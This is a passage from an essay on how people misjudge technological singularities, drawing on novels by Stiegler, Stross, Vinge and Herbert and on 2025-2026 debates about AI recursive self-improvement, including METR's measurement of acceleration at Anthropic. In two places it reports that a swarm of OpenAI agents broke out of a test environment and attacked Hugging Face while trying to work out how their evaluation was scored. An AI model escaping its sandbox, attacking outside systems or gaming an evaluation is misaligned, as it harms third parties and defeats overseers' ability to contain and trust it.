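A person can miss a transformation because she is taking part in it. In Marc Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", which defines the singularity as change too fast to keep up with, a woman accepts one new technology after another. Leveau-Vallier's short note on the story, also titled *The Gentle Seduction* (2016), mentions headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality. Each one worries the woman until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter".

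She compares each step with the last one she accepted, not with the life she started from. A hundred successive improvements of 15% multiply to a more than millionfold gain, though none is alarming on its own. The technology also changes the person judging it. If each device makes her better able to cope with the next, the effort of keeping up may never overwhelm her, so by the story's own definition she can live through a singularity without experiencing one. It is less clear whether this counts as a mistake. Her fears about each step may have been groundless, but the word "seduction" in the title suggests that she ends up somewhere her younger self would have refused to go.

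The enclaves in *Accelerando* misread the change in the world outside because they stay out of it, "mistaking acceleration for collapse". About two billion mostly unmodified humans live behind walls on Earth while the rest of civilisation moves into the processors around the sun. They resented that civilisation when it was noisy, and now they can't understand why it has gone quiet. Across most of Europe, towers of windblown machinery have wiped out the last physical traces of human civilisation.

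The narrator blames bandwidth for the ignorance of outsiders. Data can pass in and out of the shells, but there is so much computation inside that an outside observer could take in only a sliver of it. Limited bandwidth explains why the enclaves can't follow the details, but not why they get the main fact backwards, since a single sentence could tell them that most people have moved. The same passage contains better explanations. The enclaves have firewalls that let little information through. They also look for familiar signs of life, such as human bodies and cities, which disappear as life moves into the processors.

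The narrator also claims that humans could not understand the thoughts inside the shells. He compares those thoughts to a microprocessor and the human imagination to a nematode worm, which more bandwidth would not help. But he then reports what is happening inside, including the abolition of death and the flowering of a thousand ideologies, so some of it can evidently be put into words. Stross has also said on LessWrong that the narrator is Aineko, an AI that is not benevolent and looks like a pet cat because that makes people easier to manipulate. The narrator's claim should be treated with caution for this reason too, since a manipulator has an obvious interest in persuading people that they could never understand what is going on.

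Slowness is a separate problem, because an observer may understand the change and still respond too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a wise walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Two Hobbits try to rouse him against an army that is cutting down his forest. Amodei writes that AI models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

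### The case that it is already over

Some writers think that everybody in the bar has the wrong century except Pierre, who chooses 1969. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and says it was over by the end of 1918. He argues that this period met the usual requirements. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. It upended how people lived and thought, removed old constraints of distance and time, and joined humans to machines. His boldest claim is that markets and modern bureaucracies are the inhuman intelligences, since they are vast systems of information processing and control that treat people as expendable and constantly draw more of the world into themselves.

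Shalizi calls the idea that the singularity has already happened a semi-crank notion, but it is a useful test of the concept. If a list of requirements for a singularity fits the age of steam and the telegraph, it doesn't describe anything peculiar to AI. Shalizi also suggests that science fiction keeps putting the singularity in the future because we half-remember the day's events and mistake them for a dream of tomorrow. He draws on Hegel's remark that wisdom arrives only at the end of an era.

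In an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*, the science fiction writer Terry Bisson uses his mother's life to argue that the fastest technological change is already behind us. She grew up in a small Kentucky town, a night by steamboat from the nearest city. As a girl she knew the singer Caruso only as a name in the newspaper, until she heard him on a record. Then came the telephone, radio, television and a jet to New York for her son's wedding. Two weeks before she died, her daughter called her from Thailand. Bisson thinks the curve of technological change rose for centuries, shot up around 1900 and is now flattening into an S. In his view, we are mistaking refinement for an approaching singularity, since the internet was already present in the telephone and the television.

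Bisson's mother's mind often wandered near the end of her life. When he drove her along a bypass full of neon signs, she asked in delight, "What happened here?" For a moment she was comparing the road with the town of her childhood, without the decades in between, a comparison that Stiegler's heroine never makes.

Both arguments work well against the first two meanings of the word, accelerating change and the limit on prediction, but they don't address the third. Shalizi himself says that his markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way we experience intelligence. They helped produce better technology, but the people inside them did the inventing, and Good asked what happens when the inventors are machines. A past singularity also wouldn't rule out another. The two writers disagree on the date too, since Shalizi's singularity had ended before Bisson's mother heard a president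 on the radio.

Bisson's claim that the curve is flattening depends on what he plots, since passenger aircraft support it but computing does not. His test for mere refinement is also too easy to pass, because by that test the telephone would count as a refinement of the telegraph. His claim that computers will never tell us anything we haven't told them to tell us now looks wrong. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

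### Has an AI takeoff begun?

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that we were "past the event horizon" and the takeoff had started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Somebody falling through the horizon of a very large black hole would feel nothing special, which makes it a convenient metaphor for a change that hardly anyone has noticed. Altman expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes while intelligence and energy became wildly abundant. He said that wonders become routine and then table stakes, which is close to the experience of Stiegler's heroine.

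Altman also wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is one smooth curve. This is true, but it undermines his announcement, because a curve that looks the same from every point gives no reason to say that takeoff started in 2025 rather than 2015. His better evidence was that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a larval form of recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2025) described a heated argument about the claim on social media and suggested that new research might prove him right.

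A year later Altman went further, telling a podcast in July that we are now "in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Agents running on OpenAI models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also said that we were in the singularity. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He granted that the models had crossed a boundary, but said a real singularity would also need AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. These agents were trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. On Altman's gradual version, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new ability can count as a further sign that the singularity has arrived, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

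Altman also has a product to sell. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of his statements seem more like pitches than attempts to think about the future, and often read like a teenager's first science fiction novel. Stross wrote on LessWrong that current AI was a hype bubble, and that he was pretty certain it would burst within months. One reader asked him for a testable prediction, perhaps about the chipmaker Nvidia's share price in six months. Another replied that the dotcom crash had not stopped the internet from taking over the market. A bubble concerns prices, so even a crash would not settle whether takeoff had begun.

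Amodei has been more specific. In a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the public swings every few months between thinking that AI has stalled and thinking that everything has changed, while the models' abilities rise smoothly. He thought AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor. By September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he said that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not mean the fully autonomous kind. He wanted companies to slow down in response and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Because Amodei's claim is about a feedback loop, measurements could in principle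 show whether he is right.

Some novelists have long taken the sceptical side of this argument. Ramez Naam, whose case for diminishing returns appears above, published two guest posts on Stross's blog in 2014, including "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears". Another novelist, Hertling (2014), replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* that the question resembles the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying many poorly known quantities. Two careful people who make slightly different guesses for each quantity can reach very different answers. This seems a fair explanation of why the argument lasted so long, but by 2026 people had evidence as well as guesses.

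The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

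Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times if the data include models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports by far the highest numbers, which came from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. Users of its best internal model said that they were, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's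 speed doesn't measure how fast the whole company works.

An observer's judgment also depends on which models they can see. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that anyone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. The line appears to steepen around October 2025, so if METR is right, the change began about three months before Amodei described a smooth rise. The public is in something like the position of the *Field Circus*, receiving a late and partial summary. The obstacle in this case is secrecy, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown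 Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details could show other developers how to go faster.

Even characters with all the evidence could not tell from one doubling of the pace which curve they were on. The hyperbola in the table has doubled its growth rate by year 25, but a lasting one-off improvement in research methods would also double the pace and then leave it there. The next doubling would distinguish the two, since it should take half as long if growth is hyperbolic. The choice of scale also complicates the question, because an exponential looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

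Anthropic had tried to avoid an argument over definitions by setting a threshold in advance. As Rodriguez explains it, the company would cross the threshold when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic said it had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not part of the investigation, read the November report and thought the company probably already had. METR's estimates are consistent with either view, since they range from well below a twofold speed-up to well above it. If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, its own contribution is a speed-up of about 1.8, which is below the threshold. McCandlish says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, and he has promised a report with Anthropic's own answer.

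## Working out what caused the change

In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), about 300 people wake fifty million years from now to an Earth with no one else on it, and they argue about why everyone else disappeared. The possible explanations are war, alien invasion, ecological ruin and transcendence, meaning that humanity changed into something that no longer needed the planet. A detective solves the murder of one of the group's leaders but can't explain the disappearance, largely because the two events left such different evidence.

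### Survivors who saw nothing

The survivors crossed the gap in bobbles, which are mirrored, spherical force fields. Time stops inside a bobble for a set period, so a traveller comes out no older, perhaps millions of years later, and can't go back. Even a nuclear explosion can't break one, as Varga (1987) explains in *Put government in a museum*. In the earlier novel *The Peace War* (1984), the Peace Authority takes over most of the world by sealing up anything that might help to make a weapon, before anyone knows that bobbles eventually burst.

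People jumped into the future from different dates. About a hundred members of the Peace Authority left early, in a bobble that is still intact when the story starts. The government of New Mexico left at the end of the twenty-first century. It was the last government on Earth and, as Varga recounts, had become a tourist attraction where visitors could pay taxes, vote and watch a real Congress. Its president and his followers jumped 500 years ahead and found nobody. Wil Brierson, a policeman from roughly the same period, went involuntarily when a criminal he was investigating sent him ten thousand years into the future. The "high-techs" left last. They brought spaceships, medicine that prevents ageing, and private arsenals larger than those of twentieth-century countries.

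Anyone whose bobble burst before the disappearance rejoined the rest of humanity and presumably shared its fate. The only people left are those who were in stasis at the time, so there are no witnesses.

The best evidence comes from Tunç Blumenthal, who was the last to leave. He remembers that by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, which he considers the basis of all progress. He guesses that by the middle of that century they could have achieved any goal that could be stated without contradiction. Fifty years later people would still have had goals, but neither he nor his listeners could have understood them. He therefore thinks it absurd to call the event "the Extinction", as the others do, and calls it a Singularity. According to the Long Now Foundation, in the record that the characters piece together, innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then days,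 and then the record stops.

Physical traces don't help much. In the passage on Worlds Without End's *Marooned in Realtime* page, the survivors have just blasted the area around the Peace Authority's bobble with about a hundred times the energy of the Krakatoa eruption. The narrator expects nature to recover within a century or two. The scars of a war would presumably fade as well, so the absence of ruins after fifty million years means very little. The New Mexicans arrived within a few centuries of the event, but the early arrivals found only ambiguous clues.

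One of the high-techs, Della Lu, spent most of nine thousand years alone, exploring the galaxy. She found that intelligent life is extremely rare and that two other civilisations had vanished in a similar way long ago. That counts against any cause peculiar to Earth. But the pattern would be the same if an invader were destroying one civilisation after another, or if technological species tended to destroy themselves.

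### Why the murder is easier to solve

Yelén and Marta Korolev, the couple who gathered the survivors, calculate that humanity will have just enough genetic diversity to survive if the people in the Peace Authority's bobble join them. That bobble will burst sometime in the next hundred thousand years, so everyone goes into stasis to wait. But someone has tampered with the Korolevs' computers, which leave Marta outside and keep the others in stasis far longer than planned. She lives on the empty Earth until she dies of old age.

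Yelén asks Brierson to find the killer. In Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), the novelist Jo Walton notes that Brierson isn't the great detective people take him for. After he vanished, his son wrote a series of books with him as the hero, and people born later believed them. The survivors have therefore drawn a false conclusion from the records of their own past, even about someone they can talk to.

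Even so, Brierson has a good deal to work with. Only the seven high-techs had the means to commit the crime, and he treats even Yelén as a suspect. Marta left a diary, which Walton calls the key to who murdered her. The killer is also still alive and nearby, so Brierson can provoke a reaction. When the killer comes to think that Brierson is getting too close, he seizes every high-tech's machines except Della Lu's and attacks, and the battle kills about half of the remaining humans.

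Brierson names the murderer, but according to Kirkus Reviews (1986) he also realises that the group contains two dangerous megalomaniacs. The second had sabotaged the group's medical equipment and the store of fertilised eggs with which the Korolevs planned to repopulate the world. An investigator who assumed that one culprit was responsible for everything would have been wrong. The disappearance could also have had a combination of causes, such as a war over who would control the new intelligence, and someone who ruled out single causes one at a time would miss it.

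Reviewers disagreed about the detective story in *Marooned in Realtime*. Kirkus Reviews called it gripping, while Publishers Weekly called it a bust as a mystery because only a few of the characters are more than stick figures. That complaint is fair from a reader who wants to work out the killer's motive, but it doesn't affect the contrast between the murder and humanity's disappearance. The survivors have no complete list of suspects for the disappearance and no diary from its last days. If something did remove humanity on purpose, it is no longer around for Brierson to provoke.

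### What a clue is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how little the survivors can learn from their evidence. Suppose they first give war a probability of 0.5, invasion 0.3 and transcendence 0.2. This example leaves out ecological ruin to keep the arithmetic short. To update these figures with Bayes' rule when they find new evidence, they multiply each probability by the likelihood of finding that evidence if the explanation were true. Then they divide each result by the total of all three, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

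The empty Earth is the survivors' most striking evidence, but it doesn't help them choose between the three explanations if it is equally likely under all three. If that likelihood is *L*, the products are 0.5*L*, 0.3*L* and 0.2*L*. These add up to *L*, and dividing each by *L* gives back the figures the survivors started with. This is true however small *L* is, and so however surprising the empty Earth is.

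Suppose somebody finds a clue that is twice as likely under transcendence as under either rival. We double the 0.2 for transcendence to 0.4 and leave the rivals at 0.5 and 0.3. The three numbers now add up to 1.2, so the probability of transcendence rises to 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33.

| What the survivors learn | War | Invasion | Transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
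| Evidence equally likely under all three | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One clue twice as likely under transcendence | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Two such clues | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Proof that there was no war, and nothing else | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

After one such clue, war is still the best guess. The survivors would need six independent clues of this kind to become more than 90% sure of transcendence. Six of Blumenthal's memories wouldn't be independent, since he could be mistaken about the whole period. In the last row, the survivors have eliminated the leading theory, but the probability of invasion rises the most.

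Blumenthal's testimony may not count as even one clue of this strength. We would expect rapid progress before transcendence, but it could easily precede a war too, because people who can achieve almost any goal can also build correspondingly powerful weapons. The sudden end of the record fits both transcendence and war. Aliens, however, might invade at any stage of a civilisation's history, so it would be a coincidence if they came just when progress was fastest. The testimony therefore probably weakens the invasion theory most, unless the progress attracted the invaders.

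### Does Vinge eliminate the rivals fairly?

In the *Introduction* to *Singularities*, Raulerson (2013) says that Vinge dismisses the novel's theories one by one until "only one possible explanation remains". In Raulerson's mocking summary, Vinge rejects alien invasion as too pessimistic, ecological crisis as "tree-hugging nonsense", and nuclear war as a twentieth-century worry that underrates human resourcefulness. By this logic, Raulerson says, human beings couldn't simply have died off, so they must have moved on to a higher order of existence.

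Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, writes more soberly that Vinge dismisses the rival theories as the paranoid "chronocentrism" of the twenty-first century. Chronocentrism here means mistaking the fears of one's own period for permanent truths.

If these summaries are right, the elimination isn't sound, because a theory can be gloomy or old-fashioned and still be true. The charge of chronocentrism also applies to Blumenthal, who left when progress was speeding up and uses that acceleration to explain the disappearance. In his guess about the middle of the twenty-third century, he assumes that the trend continued after he left, which he couldn't check.

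The bobbles provide a better argument against war as the cause. By the twenty-third century, people could shelter in bobbles, which nuclear weapons couldn't break. If they had seen a war coming, many should have taken refuge, and the Korolevs should have found far more than 300 survivors. The argument is weaker if the attack came without warning, or if the refugees set their bobbles to last longer than fifty million years.

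Elimination also depends on having a complete list of possible causes. Suppose the survivors give a probability of 0.2 to some cause that nobody has thought of, and reduce the others in proportion, to 0.4 for war, 0.24 for invasion and 0.16 for transcendence. If they then rule out war and invasion, transcendence rises only to 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44, so the unknown cause is more likely than transcendence. Blumenthal cannot easily object that 0.2 is too high, because he says that the people of the time had goals beyond our understanding.

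Transcendence is also a difficult explanation because nobody in Vinge's novel stayed behind, presumably not even people who had turned down every improvement on offer. *Accelerando*, by contrast, has walled enclaves. It is hard to see why everyone would have chosen to leave, and if the change took some people against their will, then for them it was much the same as an extinction.

The theory is also vague about what posthumans would do with the Earth. They might have taken it apart for its matter, as the Vile Offspring do with other planets, or stayed and rebuilt it. Because the theory allows for these outcomes as well as an empty, forested planet, finding the planet empty and forested isn't strong evidence for it.

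Critics differ over whether the novel settles the matter. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry takes it as fact that an evolving humanity left the Earth behind. Stephens also thinks that humanity transcended, though he adds that the characters can't say what the vanished people are now, where they are or what they are doing. In his afterword, which Varga summarises, Vinge predicts a metamorphosis of the human animal that we can't foresee but may live through. He also wonders whether it has already happened to extraterrestrials, which would explain why we hear nothing from them. Brierson and the others have only the evidence inside the story, which gives them good reason to take transcendence seriously but much less reason to treat it as the only possibility left.

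### The Mailman and Rabbit

In two of Vinge's other stories, the cause of the trouble is still active, and the characters misidentify it. The hackers of "True Names" (1981) work under invented identities, because anyone who learns a hacker's legal name, or "true name", can blackmail him or turn him in. When the Mailman begins to gather power on the network, they assume that he has a true name too.

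The hackers' main clue is that the Mailman never holds a conversation. He sends messages and replies only after long delays, which is how he got his nickname. A cautious person might delay replies to be hard to trace. An alien's replies would also be slow if its signals took hours to arrive, and the hackers do come to suspect an invasion from space. The Mailman is actually a program without enough computing power to imitate a person at conversational speed. Since all three explanations would account for slow replies, the hackers can't tell from the delays which one is correct. Erythrina learns the truth only after the fight, when she traces the Mailman to the abandoned government project.

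In *Rainbows End* (2006), the characters make the opposite mistake and overlook an exotic explanation in favour of an ordinary one. The novel is set in a near future where people wear their computers, see information through contact lenses and often meet as projected images. Intelligence officers from Europe, Japan and India are looking for the makers of a mind-control technology, after someone infected the crowd at a soccer match with a modified virus and then used an advertisement to make them buy honeyed nougat. They get help from a figure who calls himself Rabbit and sometimes appears as a bunny chewing a carrot.

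James Pulizzi writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that the characters don't seriously consider that Rabbit may be an AI because they are so used to dealing with other people at a distance. A few of the officers suspect it but can't prove it. Pulizzi treats Rabbit as an AI that emerged from the network, and the novel hints strongly at this without quite confirming it. The carrot and the bunny costume are very weak evidence that Rabbit is an AI, since people in this world constantly appear in disguise and a playful human could easily choose the same one.

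The officers also wrongly suspect the Americans of being behind the technology. The man responsible is Alfred Vaz, the Indian officer helping to run the investigation. Brierson guarded against the possibility that an investigator was responsible when he kept Yelén on his list. In *Rainbows End*, Rabbit discovers Vaz's role but wants the technology for itself.

### The hidden narrator of *Accelerando*

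In *Accelerando*, readers themselves misidentify the agent. Most never ask who is telling the story, because it looks like ordinary third-person narration. When Stross explained on LessWrong that the narrator is Aineko, he added that the human "survivors" in the final chapter "aren't even themselves", but simulations Aineko is running for its own reasons. The reader he was correcting had gone back through the book to write a post about it, and admitted having missed or perhaps forgotten this.

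He was more blunt in a 2026 comment on Hacker News, posted as cstross. By the end of the book, he wrote, the human species is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories recalled by "something arguably not alive". He was objecting to people who read the novel as optimistic. The last chapter appears to be about a family that has escaped the Vile Offspring and reached the stars, but on his account nobody escaped, and Aineko makes its last offer to a copy of Manfred that it runs itself.

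A careful reader could find hints that Aineko might be the narrator. In the last chapter of Stross (2005), a cat-like beast wants Manni, a child of about seven, to take it to his father, and promises him a story afterwards. When he refuses, it threatens to rip his face off, and a moment later it purrs around his ankles. Manni can tell that it is manipulating him. If Aineko is the narrator, the bribe is a good joke, because the reader has been accepting a story from the cat for the whole book.

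But the joke is easy to see only for someone who already knows the answer. Suppose that one third-person novel in a thousand has a secret narrator who is also a character, and that a scene like this is ten times as likely in such a book as in other novels. The scene would then raise the probability of a secret narrator from 0.1% to only about 1%. Rereading the final chapter would help even less in working out whether the people in it are real, because perfect simulations would say and do exactly what the originals would have done.

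The remaining evidence is Stross's own account, which he gave about twenty years after publication. He knows best what he intended, though readers who think that only the text counts may disagree with him. His account explains how the narrator knows what goes on inside the shells around the sun, though an ordinary omniscient narrator could know this by convention. Readers who want a definite answer have to look outside the story, as they do with Vinge's afterword.

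### The attack on Hugging Face

This last comparison comes from neither the novels nor their critics. In a recent case, investigators also found it much easier to learn who was responsible than why. Hugging Face was attacked between July 11 and 13, 2026, and disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on July 20, about a week after the attack, that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out. Investigating the motive took more than a month longer. METR's investigation, published on August 26, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR had much more evidence than the survivors in *Marooned in Realtime*, because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, a record more like Marta's diary than an empty planet.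 Even so, METR gave this motive only as the one that seemed most likely.

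## Stories that skip, prevent or stop short of the singularity

The survivors in *Marooned in Realtime* were in stasis when everyone else disappeared, so Vinge never had to describe what happened. He told Strange Horizons in 2003 that readers of hard science fiction can often see where an author has added something to keep the future intelligible. The author may delay the arrival of superhuman minds, keep them offstage or limit their power, so that the story can still be about "human-size characters". In practice, writers skip over the singularity, end the story before it, or invent a world in which it cannot happen.

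### Skipping over it

An ellipsis is a stretch of story time that the narrative skips. In Stross's *Singularity Sky*, it comes before the first page, since the Eschaton, a superintelligence, scattered humanity long before the story begins. In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, an online discussion hosted by Lebkowsky (2003), Stross called the singularity a "perilous crack across the road forward" for anyone writing space opera, and described the Eschaton as his tap-dance around it. The Eschaton also lets Stross have faster-than-light ships without paradoxes. According to relativity, anyone who can travel faster than light can in principle send messages into the past, but the Eschaton forbids sending such messages.

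An author who skips the event can write about its consequences without explaining how it happened. Stross can put an old-fashioned imperial navy in the same story as machines that build anything on request. But readers never see how the Eschaton came about. Its restraint is also convenient for the plot, which would not work if the Eschaton interfered much more. It can move billions of people in an instant and could presumably govern them too, but it interferes only to protect its own past.

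Other writers leave the same gap without drawing attention to it. Worth remarked in *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, a 2004 *Popular Science* article, that space operas set in the year 12,000 typically gloss over how their civilisations grew out of ours. A reader who expects a singularity will want to know what happened in the missing ten thousand years. Vinge suggested another solution in 1983, a nuclear war whose survivors would live with a mixture of old and new devices that an author can describe. But a disaster would only delay the singularity. Vinge told io9, when discussing a later novel, that people who know what is possible can rebuild faster and skip whole stages.

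### Ending before takeoff

The SF Encyclopedia lists several works whose characters feel the strain of an approaching singularity but never reach it. One is David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005), which opens in the 2090s. Samson Harger, an artist, marries Eleanor Starke, a rising politician, and the government grants them a rare permit to have a child. Then a security device wrongly identifies him as a threat, and the authorities' treatment of him leaves him unable to use the medicine that keeps other people young. About forty years later, Eleanor dies in a crash, and several groups compete for the frozen head of her daughter Ellen, whom doctors could still revive. By this time, artificial minds called mentars advise the rich, and employers hire cloned workers for the known temperament of their line.

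Because Marusek stops short of the singularity, readers can still judge his world by ordinary standards. The machines are clever enough to manage a fortune, but the plot depends on who inherits it, who can afford to stay young and who has work. Readers don't find out whether the mentars will outgrow the people they serve. Anyone who accepts Good's argument will also wonder what is holding the mentars back, since nothing in the novel's physics prevents a mentar from designing a better one.

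An author can get surprisingly close to the singularity this way. The hyperbolic curve from the earlier table starts at a growth rate of 2% a year and becomes infinite at year 50. At year 45 the growth rate is 0.02/(1 − 0.02 × 45), or 20% a year, and the level is ten times what it was at the start. Life in that world would be frantic, but a novelist could describe it. A book that ended there would include hardly any of the change, even though it covered 45 of the 50 years.

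Staying near the present also makes the problem of stale inventions worse. In Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008), Vinge says near-future novels are much harder to write than far-future ones. *Rainbows End* took him about five years, and he was afraid it would look silly before he had handed it in. The novel includes a scheme to digitise a library by shredding its books. When he heard about Google's scanning project, he added a conversation in which one character says he thought people had already done this, and another explains the difference.

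Willison (2023) reproduces a passage in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that superintelligence would almost surely come after a time when machines were, say, 0.01% intelligent and millions of people could use them at almost no cost. As far as he knew, "not a single novelist" had realised this. That is a little sweeping, since science fiction has plenty of talking machines with limited intelligence, such as the coin-operated front door that argues with a tenant in Philip K. Dick's *Ubik* (1969). But Knuth is probably right that few writers saw such machines as an early stage on the way to superintelligence.

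### The zones of *A Fire Upon the Deep*

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the singularity can and does happen, but only in some parts of the galaxy, because the laws of physics vary with distance from the galaxy's centre and limit how intelligent anything can be and what technology will work. The characters call these regions the Zones of Thought.

| Zone | Position | Minds | Travel and messages |
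|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic centre | Almost no intelligence, even in living things | Slower than light |
| Slow Zone | Next outward, including Earth | Human intelligence, but no true AI | No faster than light |
| Beyond | Further out | AI about equal to humans | Faster than light, improving outward |
| Transcend | The outer edge and halo | Superintelligence | Faster than light |

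An essay on the website of Vinge's publisher, Macmillan, traces the idea to Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954), in which Earth drifts out of a region that had dulled every mind on the planet. Vinge divided the whole galaxy into regions that limit intelligence to different degrees. According to EBSCO's summary, travellers can cross the borders between them, but they become less intelligent as they approach the Depths. A crew that strays too far in can no longer work the controls to get out.

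Researchers open an ancient archive just inside the Transcend and release the Blight, a hostile superintelligence. One of their ships escapes with a weapon against it, the Countermeasure, and lands at the bottom of the Beyond. The local people, the Tines, have roughly medieval technology. They look like dogs, and each person is a small pack whose members think together. The Tines kill the ship's adults, and two children, Johanna and Jefri, end up in rival states. Ravna Bergsndot, who works for an interstellar information company, sets out to rescue the children with a man named Pham Nuwen and two plant-like traders, while three fleets chase them.

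The rescuers have a chance because they are travelling downward, toward the galactic centre, where everyone's computers work less well. High in the Beyond, the Blight could easily outthink any human crew, but it relies most on superior thinking and so loses the most on the way down. When the ships arrive, the fate of the galaxy depends partly on a war between the Tines, who have just learned how to make cannon from the children's data and Ravna's messages. Vinge can use the zones, which he called "a very tunable restriction on progress", to combine a medieval war, a starship chase and an attack by a superintelligence in a single plot.

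A civilisation in the Beyond that goes through a singularity becomes a Power and moves to the Transcend. In *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge explained to io9 why the other Powers don't deal with the Blight. One of them tells the humans, in effect, that it is like a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants but who doesn't want a shooting match. He also called the Blight a bottom feeder, one of the few beings of its kind that try to live near the boundary. This makes the book easier to write, because Vinge could not portray the best minds of the Transcend but could portray a lesser one that wants territory and slaves.

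Readers learn very little about what the Powers do with their time, and nobody in the novel knows who made the zones, or whether anyone did. *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a prequel, takes place entirely in the Slow Zone. *A Finite Future* (2011) points out that the prequel's characters have never been anywhere else and assume its limits apply everywhere. A younger Pham hopes to find something better toward the galactic core, which is the worst possible direction. People there still want superior minds despite the limits. One society in *Deepness* infects people with a virus that fixes their attention on a single subject, and uses them as tools where we might use AI.

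The device is least believable at the border of the Slow Zone. A human brain is a physical system, and it works there, so the zone would have to allow a brain made of cells while preventing a machine that does the same thing. The limit would also have to fall just about where human intelligence stops. Vinge himself told io9 that the zones rest on what is essentially a magical assumption, and that in reality he thought we were all in the Slow Zone.

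At the end, Pham activates the Countermeasure, and the Slow Zone surges outward for thousands of light years. It swallows the Blight, but it also strands or destroys many civilisations that depended on faster technology. The Kara.Reviews review of *A Fire Upon the Deep* calls this "almost a deus ex machina", though one with terrible consequences. Vinge does prepare for it: the zone boundaries shift throughout the novel, and careful captains carry slower engines in case a boundary overtakes them. The stronger complaint is that humans and Tines don't win on their own. They bring the weapon to the point of use, but something far more intelligent designed it, and a Power gave Pham the knowledge to activate it.

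### The ban in *Dune*

In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a religious commandment has forbidden thinking machines since the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt that destroyed them about ten thousand years before the story. The name alludes to Samuel Butler, who imagined machines gaining power over humans in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Herbert says little about what went wrong, but an old woman tells the young hero, Paul, that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, and that other people who had machines then enslaved them. This sounds more like people using machines to rule others than like a singularity.

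Human abilities matter more in a world without computers. Mentats train themselves to calculate and analyse, and the navigators of the Spacing Guild use a drug to foresee a safe course between the stars. The ban covers only machines, so *Dune* excludes artificial superintelligence but still includes a form of intelligence amplification. Paul is the product of a long breeding programme, and when he takes the drug he sees the possible futures of his whole society.

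A ban, unlike a law of physics, has to be enforced every year and on every planet. If its chance of failing is the same each year, that chance must be about 1 in 14,400 for the ban to have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years. Laws have rarely been that reliable. Vinge thought legal prevention hopeless for another reason. In a 1997 interview, reprinted in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that superhuman technology would give an enormous and immediate advantage to whoever built it, so laws against it, if they guaranteed anything, would guarantee that the people who passed them lost.

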